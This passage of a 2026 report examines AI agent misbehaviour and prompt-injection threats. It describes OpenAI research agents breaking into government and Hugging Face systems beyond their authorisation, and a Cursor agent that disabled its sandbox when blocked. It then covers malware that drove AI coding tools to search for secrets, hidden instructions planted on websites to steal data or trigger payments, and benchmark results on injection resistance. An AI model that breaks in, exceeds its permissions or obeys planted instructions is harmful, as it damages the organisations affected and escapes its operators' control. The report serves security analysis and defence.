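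OpenAI had also sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency noticed it the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, though the government was slow as well. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says investigators would also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach.

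OpenAI later named three other Australian bodies whose websites its models had accessed without authorisation: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. OpenAI said the models had not accessed any individual patient, medical or crime records, Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

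### More than 100 notices

OpenAI found the Australian cases in a review of its agents' past activity, which it widened after some of the agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI is working backwards month by month, using about 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems filter the results of a broad search three times, and human investigators then examine each remaining case.

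By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of the organisation's systems. It also sends one when it is unsure, for instance about whether an organisation meant certain data to be public. A notice is not proof of damage, and Zahn quotes OpenAI's statement that a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed".

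Some of the activity was a nuisance rather than a theft. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes agents that left messages for one another on wikis, which are websites that any visitor can edit. On US government sites, agents used publicly available developer keys to read Census Bureau data, and OpenAI found no improper access to Census accounts.

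In at least one case, described by OpenAI, the security firm Irregular ran an evaluation in a test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. The model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and operated the site with credentials it found. Irregular has not identified any effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account.

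OpenAI has not finished its review, so an organisation that has not received a notice can't be sure that OpenAI's agents left it alone. OpenAI expects to send more notices, some of them about events from months ago. One month into the review, it had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI, and California says the company has not been open enough. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. This number can't be compared with the 100 notices, because one loss of control can affect several organisations or none. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a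 problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they should not have been.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of OpenAI's claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems, including its monitoring when an evaluation requires it.

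### How much of this applies to products?

The agents in OpenAI's review came from its research environment, and none of them was doing a task for a ChatGPT user. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI has conceded that some of its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". According to NPR, the company also admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A model in training may also behave differently from the version customers get.

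These cases therefore don't give a failure rate for ChatGPT, let alone for another company's assistant. They don't give one for OpenAI's research either, because OpenAI has not finished counting the failures. Information Age quotes a description of the review as covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

An agent can go beyond its permission while working on a harmless request. The Medicare agent was looking for spending figures and broke into a server after failing to get data elsewhere. Agents in products also run into missing data and blocked commands. Cursor's agent, for example, switched off its sandbox unprompted when the sandbox blocked a command. Product designers should not assume that an agent with a harmless task will stop when it meets a barrier.

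In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the access, even though it had its own agent's logs. A customer organisation that keeps no logs of what its assistants do might never discover such behaviour.

An agent in a product can do harm more easily in one respect, because it doesn't have to break into anything. The Medicare agent had to exploit a weakness to reach the files, but an assistant with permission to send and delete mail can already send the wrong message or delete one the user needs. For the same reason, better security at Instacart would not have prevented Fowler's order.

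Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's capabilities and safety, says that monitoring of internal use at the company flagged fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of being flagged, about 2% of such tasks would contain at least one flagged completion.

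The true share of tasks could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the flagged completions may come mostly from a few difficult tasks. But monitoring can miss cases, and Anthropic's staff probably give the model different work and permissions than a customer who has connected a mailbox would.

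## Have attackers used these weaknesses against real users?

Attackers have used AI coding tools to attack the developers who installed them. The most notable case, in August 2025, was part of an attack that exposed the passwords and keys of more than 1,700 people. There is much weaker evidence that prompt injection has harmed people who use an assistant for mail or browsing. Researchers have found planted instructions on live websites and criminals selling tools to write them, but have not shown that an ordinary user lost money or data as a result.

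### The malicious Nx packages

Nx is a popular set of tools for building software. Programmers download it from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* explains that an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows on GitHub and stole a token for publishing new versions. The attacker then uploaded malicious versions directly to npm, so inspecting the project's source code would not have revealed them. The first appeared late on 26 August 2025, and Kurmi (2025), of the security firm StepSecurity, says they remained available for just over five hours.

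On a developer's computer, the malware used ordinary code to collect GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other secrets. It also looked for the command-line tools of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with approval prompts switched off and told it to list files that might be worth stealing. The malware then posted the stolen data in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could copy it.

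The attacker's program was already running on the computer and gave the AI tool its instructions directly, as the user would have, so strictly speaking this was not prompt injection.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, counted more than 2,000 different working secrets in the leaked data. The attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them organisations. GitHub removed the repositories with the leaked secrets, but more than 24 hours later almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked.

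The AI tools contributed little to this damage, and the attack's ordinary code would have done most of it without them. About half of the victims had an AI tool installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attackers added the phrase "penetration testing" to the prompt, apparently to make the search look authorised, but this led to more refusals. Gemini's default limits on which folders it may open blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, the tools searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. Wiz found that the AI part of the attack succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and that the 20,000 files it produced contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

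### The tampered Amazon Q extension

A month earlier, an attacker had inserted destructive instructions into Amazon's official VS Code extension for its coding assistant, Amazon Q. The extension is open source, so outsiders can propose changes to it. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change on 13 July 2025 and received administrator credentials. Amazon released the tampered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), the added prompt contained instructions to erase the user's files and AWS resources.

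The code reached customers, but AWS (2025) states that a syntax error stopped it from running, so it changed nothing on their systems. Amazon replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. News reports often cite the extension's more than 964,000 installations, but that figure counts all installations since its launch, and far fewer people may have had the tampered version.

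The attacker also wrote the code not to run in testing environments, according to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*. Amazon's tests might therefore have missed a version without the error.

### Worms that use assistants' settings

In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, infected packages that developers use. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, produced with the security project OWASP, reports that the first wave compromised more than 170 packages. OpenAI confirmed that this wave reached two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited number of credentials. The second wave put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

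The malware exploited Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor configuration files, which could let it run again later. The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer in October 2026 was an attempt at something similar. SC Media does not report the damage done through the assistants separately, but judging by the Nx figures, it may have been a small part of the total.

### Planted instructions on the public web

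Prompt injection itself is easiest to look for on web pages, because anyone can read them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month, mostly from the English-speaking web. Google first searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results. This filtering was necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

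Google reported that the number of pages with malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not say how many pages contained injections, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

Many of the injections were harmless or merely self-interested. Some site owners told assistants to change their tone as a joke, and others asked them to add context to summaries. Businesses planted text to make assistants recommend them over competitors. One site tried to keep AI agents away by sending them to a page that never finished loading.

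Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. Some other pages contained commands to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google found few signs of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, so attackers did not seem to be copying them on a large scale.

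However, this method is more likely to find amateurs. A skilled attacker would avoid the phrases Google searched for, as Aim Labs did when it left any mention of AI out of its EchoLeak email. The archive also excludes most social media and all private mailboxes, where several of the most serious demonstrated attacks begin.

The security firm Forcepoint published the results of a smaller search the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes the payloads it found, including a request for secret keys and a command to delete files. One page contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and complete instructions for making the payment. Forcepoint inferred from this detail that whoever wrote the page intended to steal money and wasn't just testing, but it did not show that any agent had paid.

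According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools.

Researchers at Zscaler, another security firm, found a website that posed as the home of a Python library and used hidden keywords to rise in search results. Invisible text on the page told AI agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose small amounts to stay within agents' spending limits. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the researchers found some payments to the attacker's wallet, but none for that amount. Even a matching payment would not have settled whether an agent had paid, because the site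 also demanded money from human visitors.

Zscaler then gave 26 models the page and a payment tool in a closed test environment. Four paid: two of Meta's older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack could therefore work on an agent that has its own wallet and no approval prompt, but most people don't use an assistant that way today.

One criminal use seems clearer, though its target was not a user. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported web injections seen in actual use. One was hidden text on a scam page, meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the scammer's advertisement.

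### What criminals offer and what they use

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for writing prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for these tools on closed forums in 2026, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Buyers can use them to generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions.

The security firm Proofpoint examined samples, including an email that hid its instructions in white text on a white background. A PDF that looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement contained an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. Malware scanners found nothing wrong with the file, but Proofpoint was unsure whether an assistant would read the part that contained the instruction. A calendar invitation was more worrying because it appeared in the recipient's calendar without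 her accepting it. Its hidden text instructed the assistant to upload data and then delete the instructions. Sellers were also planning to put instructions in online advertisements, where an agent could encounter them on an otherwise legitimate website.

These methods resemble the ones researchers had demonstrated against ChatGPT and Gemini a year earlier. But Proofpoint saw only advertisements and samples, not victims, and had not observed regular or large-scale use. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes several of the techniques as still experimental at the time of Proofpoint's research. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change their habits while deceiving people works so well. Google makes a similar argument about costs and benefits, and expects more attacks as agents become more capable and therefore more valuable targets.

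The security firm Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that jailbreaking remained the most popular AI topic. The 67% figure combines three subjects, so it doesn't show how much discussion of prompt injection grew, and it doesn't measure how often criminals used the technique.

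Sellers on the forums may also exaggerate some of what they advertise. One claimed that his hacking tool, which runs on stolen AI keys, had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 computers, but Bitsight could not verify this. If the tool works as described, the owners of the stolen keys pay for attacks on other people's systems.

Forum members also discussed FakeGit, a campaign already under way that used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers, so the attackers had to deceive only the person looking for a tool.

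### Malicious skills and servers

Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including npm packages, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills it had flagged as suspicious. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description, which the assistant reads when it decides what to use.

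These percentages are shares of the skills Ox flagged, so they don't mean that about a quarter of all skills are malicious. If Ox had checked 10,000 skills and flagged 100, prompt injection or tool poisoning would have appeared in 26 skills, or 0.26% of those checked. Ox also sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such components.

Data from the antivirus company ESET give a better idea of what proportion of all skills are malicious, though ESET also sells protection. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET examined 900,000 skills and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. If all the blocked skills were among the 900,000, about one skill in 300 was malicious.

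In Ox's comparison of methods, none of the flagged skills ran harmful code on installation, while 44% contained instructions to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of them.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, but that count may overstate the number of victims. Some people may have downloaded a skill before the attackers changed it, and Help Net Security notes that skills usually don't update themselves. Many MCP servers do fetch the newest version every time an agent loads them, so a similar change there would reach existing users at once.

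### Why the number of victims is uncertain

A successful prompt injection may leave no evidence that the victim can find. In ShadowLeak, for example, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, where the user's employer could not have seen it. Providers can search their own logs but rarely publish them, so outsiders could not check Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak had affected no customers.

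Even a company with good logs may not recognise an attack. Noma Security points out that a log can show an agent loading a skill and later deleting a file. According to Help Net Security, connecting the deletion to a particular instruction in the skill "comes down to guesswork". The agent might have deleted the file by mistake.

Victims can also overlook a public theft. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and most had not known they were affected, although their secrets had been on public GitHub pages. Wiz could count the victims only because the attacker published the stolen data. Someone who quietly collected data from mailboxes would leave no such record.

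Incident databases can overcount thefts by including demonstrations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written entries, which it says do not represent its official views. One entry, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, claims that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. But ZombieAgent was a demonstration by Radware's researchers, and the entry identifies no victim.

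The monitor classes an event as an incident if harm has happened and as a hazard if harm could happen. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* describes another demonstration by researchers. It classes the demonstration as an incident, partly because the attack "could have been used maliciously", although that makes it a hazard under the monitor's definitions.

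Databases may also repeat a source that a reader has already seen. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, has a page on the Nx attack that reproduces a security company's blog post. The attack was real, but the page and the original post count as one piece of evidence for it.

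## How often do prompt injections succeed in tests?

Outsiders can rarely count the victims of prompt injection, so published success rates come from tests. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, the results range from no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios to at least one in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and how the model was protected, and these two tests differed in both.

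### How a test is built

A test scenario consists of an ordinary task, the tools the assistant may use and a place where an attacker could put text. The task might be to summarise an inbox where the tester has planted an email meant to make the assistant forward a password reset to an outside address. Afterwards, the tester checks, often with a program, whether the assistant sent the message.

Some tests use the same fixed set of attacks on every model. This makes the models easy to compare, but the attacks may be old, and developers may have trained their models to resist them. Other tests use an adaptive attacker, either a person or another AI model, that changes the attack based on how the model or its defences respond.

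The tester also decides how many attempts to allow and whether to switch on the product's safeguards, such as filters for incoming text. The test measures the model alone if the safeguards are off, and is closer to what a customer uses if they are on.

Published rates also measure different things. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and five of the 100 attempts succeed. The attack success rate per attempt is 5%. The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is 10% if all five successes happened in one scenario, or 50% if they happened in five different ones. A third measure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

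### The Gray Swan benchmark

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents with planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. A competition collects ideas from many people outside the labs, although staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes co-wrote this paper.

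Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports on a benchmark that grew out of this work. Participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios that involved coding, operating a computer and using other tools. They tried to make models take harmful actions that are hard to undo, such as stealing or destroying data and making payments. The benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked well across several models. It dates from early 2026, so none of the attacks were designed for Opus 5.

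A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When attackers had 15 attempts, at least one succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest 15-attempt success rate, at 16.5%, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the 2.0% rate for 15 attempts against Opus 5.

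Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included safeguards. If they did, the comparison favored Anthropic's competitors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because participants had attacked it directly in the competition, so Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini's result with the others.

OpenAI tested its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on a larger selection of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was only 20.0% in Anthropic's test, so OpenAI's attacks were probably harder to resist or its set-up was different. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable. But each company reduced the rate by about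 two-thirds from one model to the next on its own version of the test.

### Anthropic's browser, coding and computer tests

Anthropic also has 129 browser scenarios that it keeps out of training. Professional attackers wrote the planted text, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees it. The attacker gets ten attempts at each scenario. The card reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

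Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios. For Opus 5, the figures were 3.7% and 11 scenarios. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, one attempt out of 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. These results are for extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts.

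The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimistic claim on that result of zero successes, which applies only with auto mode on. Even then, zero successes in 129 scenarios cannot rule out a small risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of a larger group, up to about 2.3% of that group could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

Neither set of results applies to someone who uses Anthropic's Claude Cowork with auto mode off. Cowork always checks incoming text for planted instructions, but Anthropic turned off even this check in the test without safeguards.

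Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows four Claude models with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. Percentages in the last three columns are the share of attempts that succeeded, and the numbers in brackets show how many scenarios had at least one success.

| Model | Gray Swan: success within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
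|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the four models on the Gray Swan benchmark but the best in the browser tests. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the benchmark, but attackers succeeded in more than half of its browser scenarios. A customer who used Gray Swan scores to choose a model for browsing could therefore have chosen badly.

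A model's settings also affect how often prompt injections succeed. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant in coding, where the attack success rate without it was 17.4%, but less resistant in the browser, where the rate without it was 17.8%.

Results from different versions of a test are not comparable. In Anthropic's earlier browser test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Those attacks came from a program that made 100 attempts per environment. Professional attackers wrote the attacks in the later test, so Opus 4.8's higher rate of 31.5% doesn't show that it was easier to deceive than Opus 4.5.

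### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan benchmark that can be checked against this formula. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

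The most likely explanation for the large shortfall after 100 attempts is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If attacks never succeed in 40% of scenarios and each attempt has an 8% chance in the other 60%, the overall chance of success is 4.8% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 60% within 100, which is close to what the test found. The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly into two groups, but this assumption fits the results much better than a single rate for all scenarios.

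More generally, if an attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability p_i, the share of scenarios broken within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. When the probabilities differ and k is greater than 1, this share is lower than if every scenario had the average probability, because many of the extra attempts go to scenarios that have already been broken or almost never will be.

The newer tests show the same pattern, with successes concentrated in a minority of scenarios. In coding, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If the chance had been the same in every scenario, 200 attempts on each would have produced at least one success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 13. In computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All 15 successes occurred in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, and all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed.

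The average of 0.54% therefore doesn't match the success rate in any of the 14 scenarios. An attacker who happened to choose the weak scenario would have about a 69% chance of success within 15 attempts, if those attempts were independent. It is better for most users that the successes were concentrated in one scenario, but users cannot tell whether their own tasks resemble it.

Repetition also works differently when an attacker sends the same text to many people. Anthropic notes that one planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 100,000 agents read the page, an attack with a 0.2% success rate would compromise about 200 of them on average. But they would all read the same text, often with the same model, so the attack might fail on almost all of them or succeed on a large share.

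### One model, five success rates

GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied a lot depending on who tested it. Its successor, Astra, did much better in the four tests that covered both models.

| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | Average success rate of planted instructions | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, Anthropic's selection | At least one success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Not tested |
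| Gray Swan, OpenAI's selection | At least one success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Share of test cases | 33.3% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's message board | Share of runs in which the agent followed planted instructions | 52% | 0% |

The lowest figures come from tests using GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI uses to write attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, succeeded against Sol. That figure alone gives a much too favourable idea of how Sol handles a hostile email.

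OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so a low rate may partly reflect the models' familiarity with GPT-Red's methods. Another reason for caution is that the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, did better than Sol in GPT-Red's test but worse on Anthropic's selection of Gray Swan attacks. In GPT-Red's test, the rates were 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. In Anthropic's selection, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

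The message board test is at the other extreme. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection, but with access to a simulated message board. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% for Sol shows that the model could fail badly, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

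*FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, tests prompt injections in office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had discovered in real products. Across the 21 models it first tested, 34.9% of the attacks succeeded. Grok 4.5 was by far the most vulnerable, at 91.4%.

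Google's newest models had the lowest rates, at 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra's rate was 7.6%, and Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 were both at 10.0%. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. PromptArmor's margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for Argon and 4.2 for Opus 5, so the test doesn't clearly separate those two, though it does separate all of these models from Sol.

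PromptArmor says that other benchmarks use simplified scenarios and outdated attacks that no longer work on the best models. The firm benefits if customers believe this. But its tests found a 10.0% success rate against Opus 5, compared with 2.0% in Anthropic's card, which at least shows that a different set of attacks can produce a much higher rate.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, looked for systematic gaps in the tests. They argue that whether an assistant should follow an instruction in a document depends on what the user asked for as well as on the instruction's wording. For example, a document may contain a request to send the completed report to a certain address. An assistant that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has done its job if she asked it to carry out the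 document's instructions.

The researchers therefore classified each attack together with the user's task and the system under attack. They used nine features, each with two possible values:

- whether the text comes from a source the system trusts
- whether the attack arrives in one piece or several
- whether the user can see the text
- whether a person could understand it without decoding or translating it
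- whether it takes effect only under a certain condition
- whether it changes the agent itself, for instance its memory
- whether it concerns the same subject as the user's request
- whether it changes which tools the agent uses or only what it does with them and what it writes
- whether it disrupts the user's original task or lets the agent finish it

Researchers applied a scheme of nine features, each with two possible values, to six documented attacks on real products and to nine benchmarks. Most benchmarks covered only a small part of the possible range. Even with all nine combined, about 19 of the 144 possible pairs of values from different features (13%) never occurred together.

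According to the paper, a filter that checks each web page separately may find nothing wrong with either half of an attack split between two pages. In one example, the first page tells a coding agent to make its files available on a local web server, and the second tells it to open that server to the internet and send the attacker the address. A filter may also miss an encoded instruction that the model can read.

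Restrictions on outside text may stop working once the agent has saved that text in its memory. An attacker can also delay an attack's effect by making it depend on a condition. For example, if an injected instruction takes effect only when the user asks to pay an invoice, a test that ends after the agent writes a summary would count the attack as a failure. The calendar attack on Gemini used a condition of this kind.

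To test whether the gaps matter in practice, the researchers used a program to generate variants of 40 office cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, giving the variants chosen features. Some variants succeeded where the original attacks had failed. Hiding instructions in scripts had similarly helped attackers in the SKILL-INJECT tests.

A larger collection of attacks may not close these gaps. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. A company that advertises thousands of test cases should also say how much they differ.

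### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures of the four companies compared here. Its Opus 5 card covers coding, computer use, browsing and other tools. For the first three, it reports success rates per attempt and per scenario, both with and without safeguards, so readers can also see the less favorable results.

OpenAI published much less in spring 2026. VentureBeat compared the companies' documents around the release of Opus 4.8 in May and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported a single score from one test of known attacks on connectors. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models had almost perfect scores. It added the GPT-Red results in August, and in September the Astra card included Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 15 attempts.

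VentureBeat found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. Meta had AgentDojo results for its openly available Llama models, but no figures for repeated attempts. These findings are from May and do not cover Gemini 4 or Meta's newer Muse models. The outside figures for those models come from Anthropic, a competitor, and PromptArmor, a vendor.

The companies' headline figures also measure different things. OpenAI's 8.5% is for Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic's 2.0% is for Opus 5 without additional safeguards. Each company helped design the tests it reports or chose which attacks to include. A fair comparison would require an independent tester to run the same current attacks against every finished product, with its normal safeguards, and publish the results for each scenario.

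### Would a low rate hold against a patient attacker?

The labs argue that their tests are harder on the model than real life. Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker, who can refine attacks on the test scenarios themselves and try up to 200 times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the assistant, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices. In the browser test, the model always sees the planted text, whereas an assistant may never retrieve a malicious email from a real mailbox.

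These arguments are good for an attack on one company's private agent, but weaker for a product that anyone can buy. An attacker can open his own account, connect a test mailbox and test the attack until it works, without sending the victim anything. Radware's researchers developed ShadowLeak in much this way. The provider might still notice the testing.

Anthropic agrees with critics of fixed benchmarks, warning in its card that they can give "a false sense of security". Its own coding test is only partly adaptive, because Shade learned its attacks on earlier models and then used them on Opus 5 in the same scenarios. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 might have exceeded the test's 0.56% success rate.

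A study by the technology company Cisco suggests that prompt injections can succeed much more often when the attacker persists over a longer conversation. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the company tested 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. From single prompts to longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

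In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's Amy Chang says single-prompt scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use". That is too sweeping, since the three Amazon models in Cisco's study were more vulnerable to single prompts than to long conversations. The study is also only indirect evidence about planted text, because Cisco's testers talked to the models directly, which is closer to jailbreaking, and could respond to each refusal. Text planted in an email usually can't be adjusted this way, although the Reprompt attack on Copilot did adapt to earlier answers.

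A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is good evidence that an attacker who copies known attacks will usually fail, but poor evidence about one who practices on the current product. Mythos 5, for example, resisted nearly all of Gray Swan's ready-made attacks, yet almost 30% of the attempts in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against it.

The security project OWASP advises designing systems on the assumption that attackers will get past the model's ability to tell instructions from data (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

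A bug bounty in which people try to hijack the newest model for a reward is the closest thing to a test with patient attackers. Anthropic included results from such a programme in earlier system cards, but it was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. It promised to add the results later.

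## Which defences do the products have, and how far do they hold?

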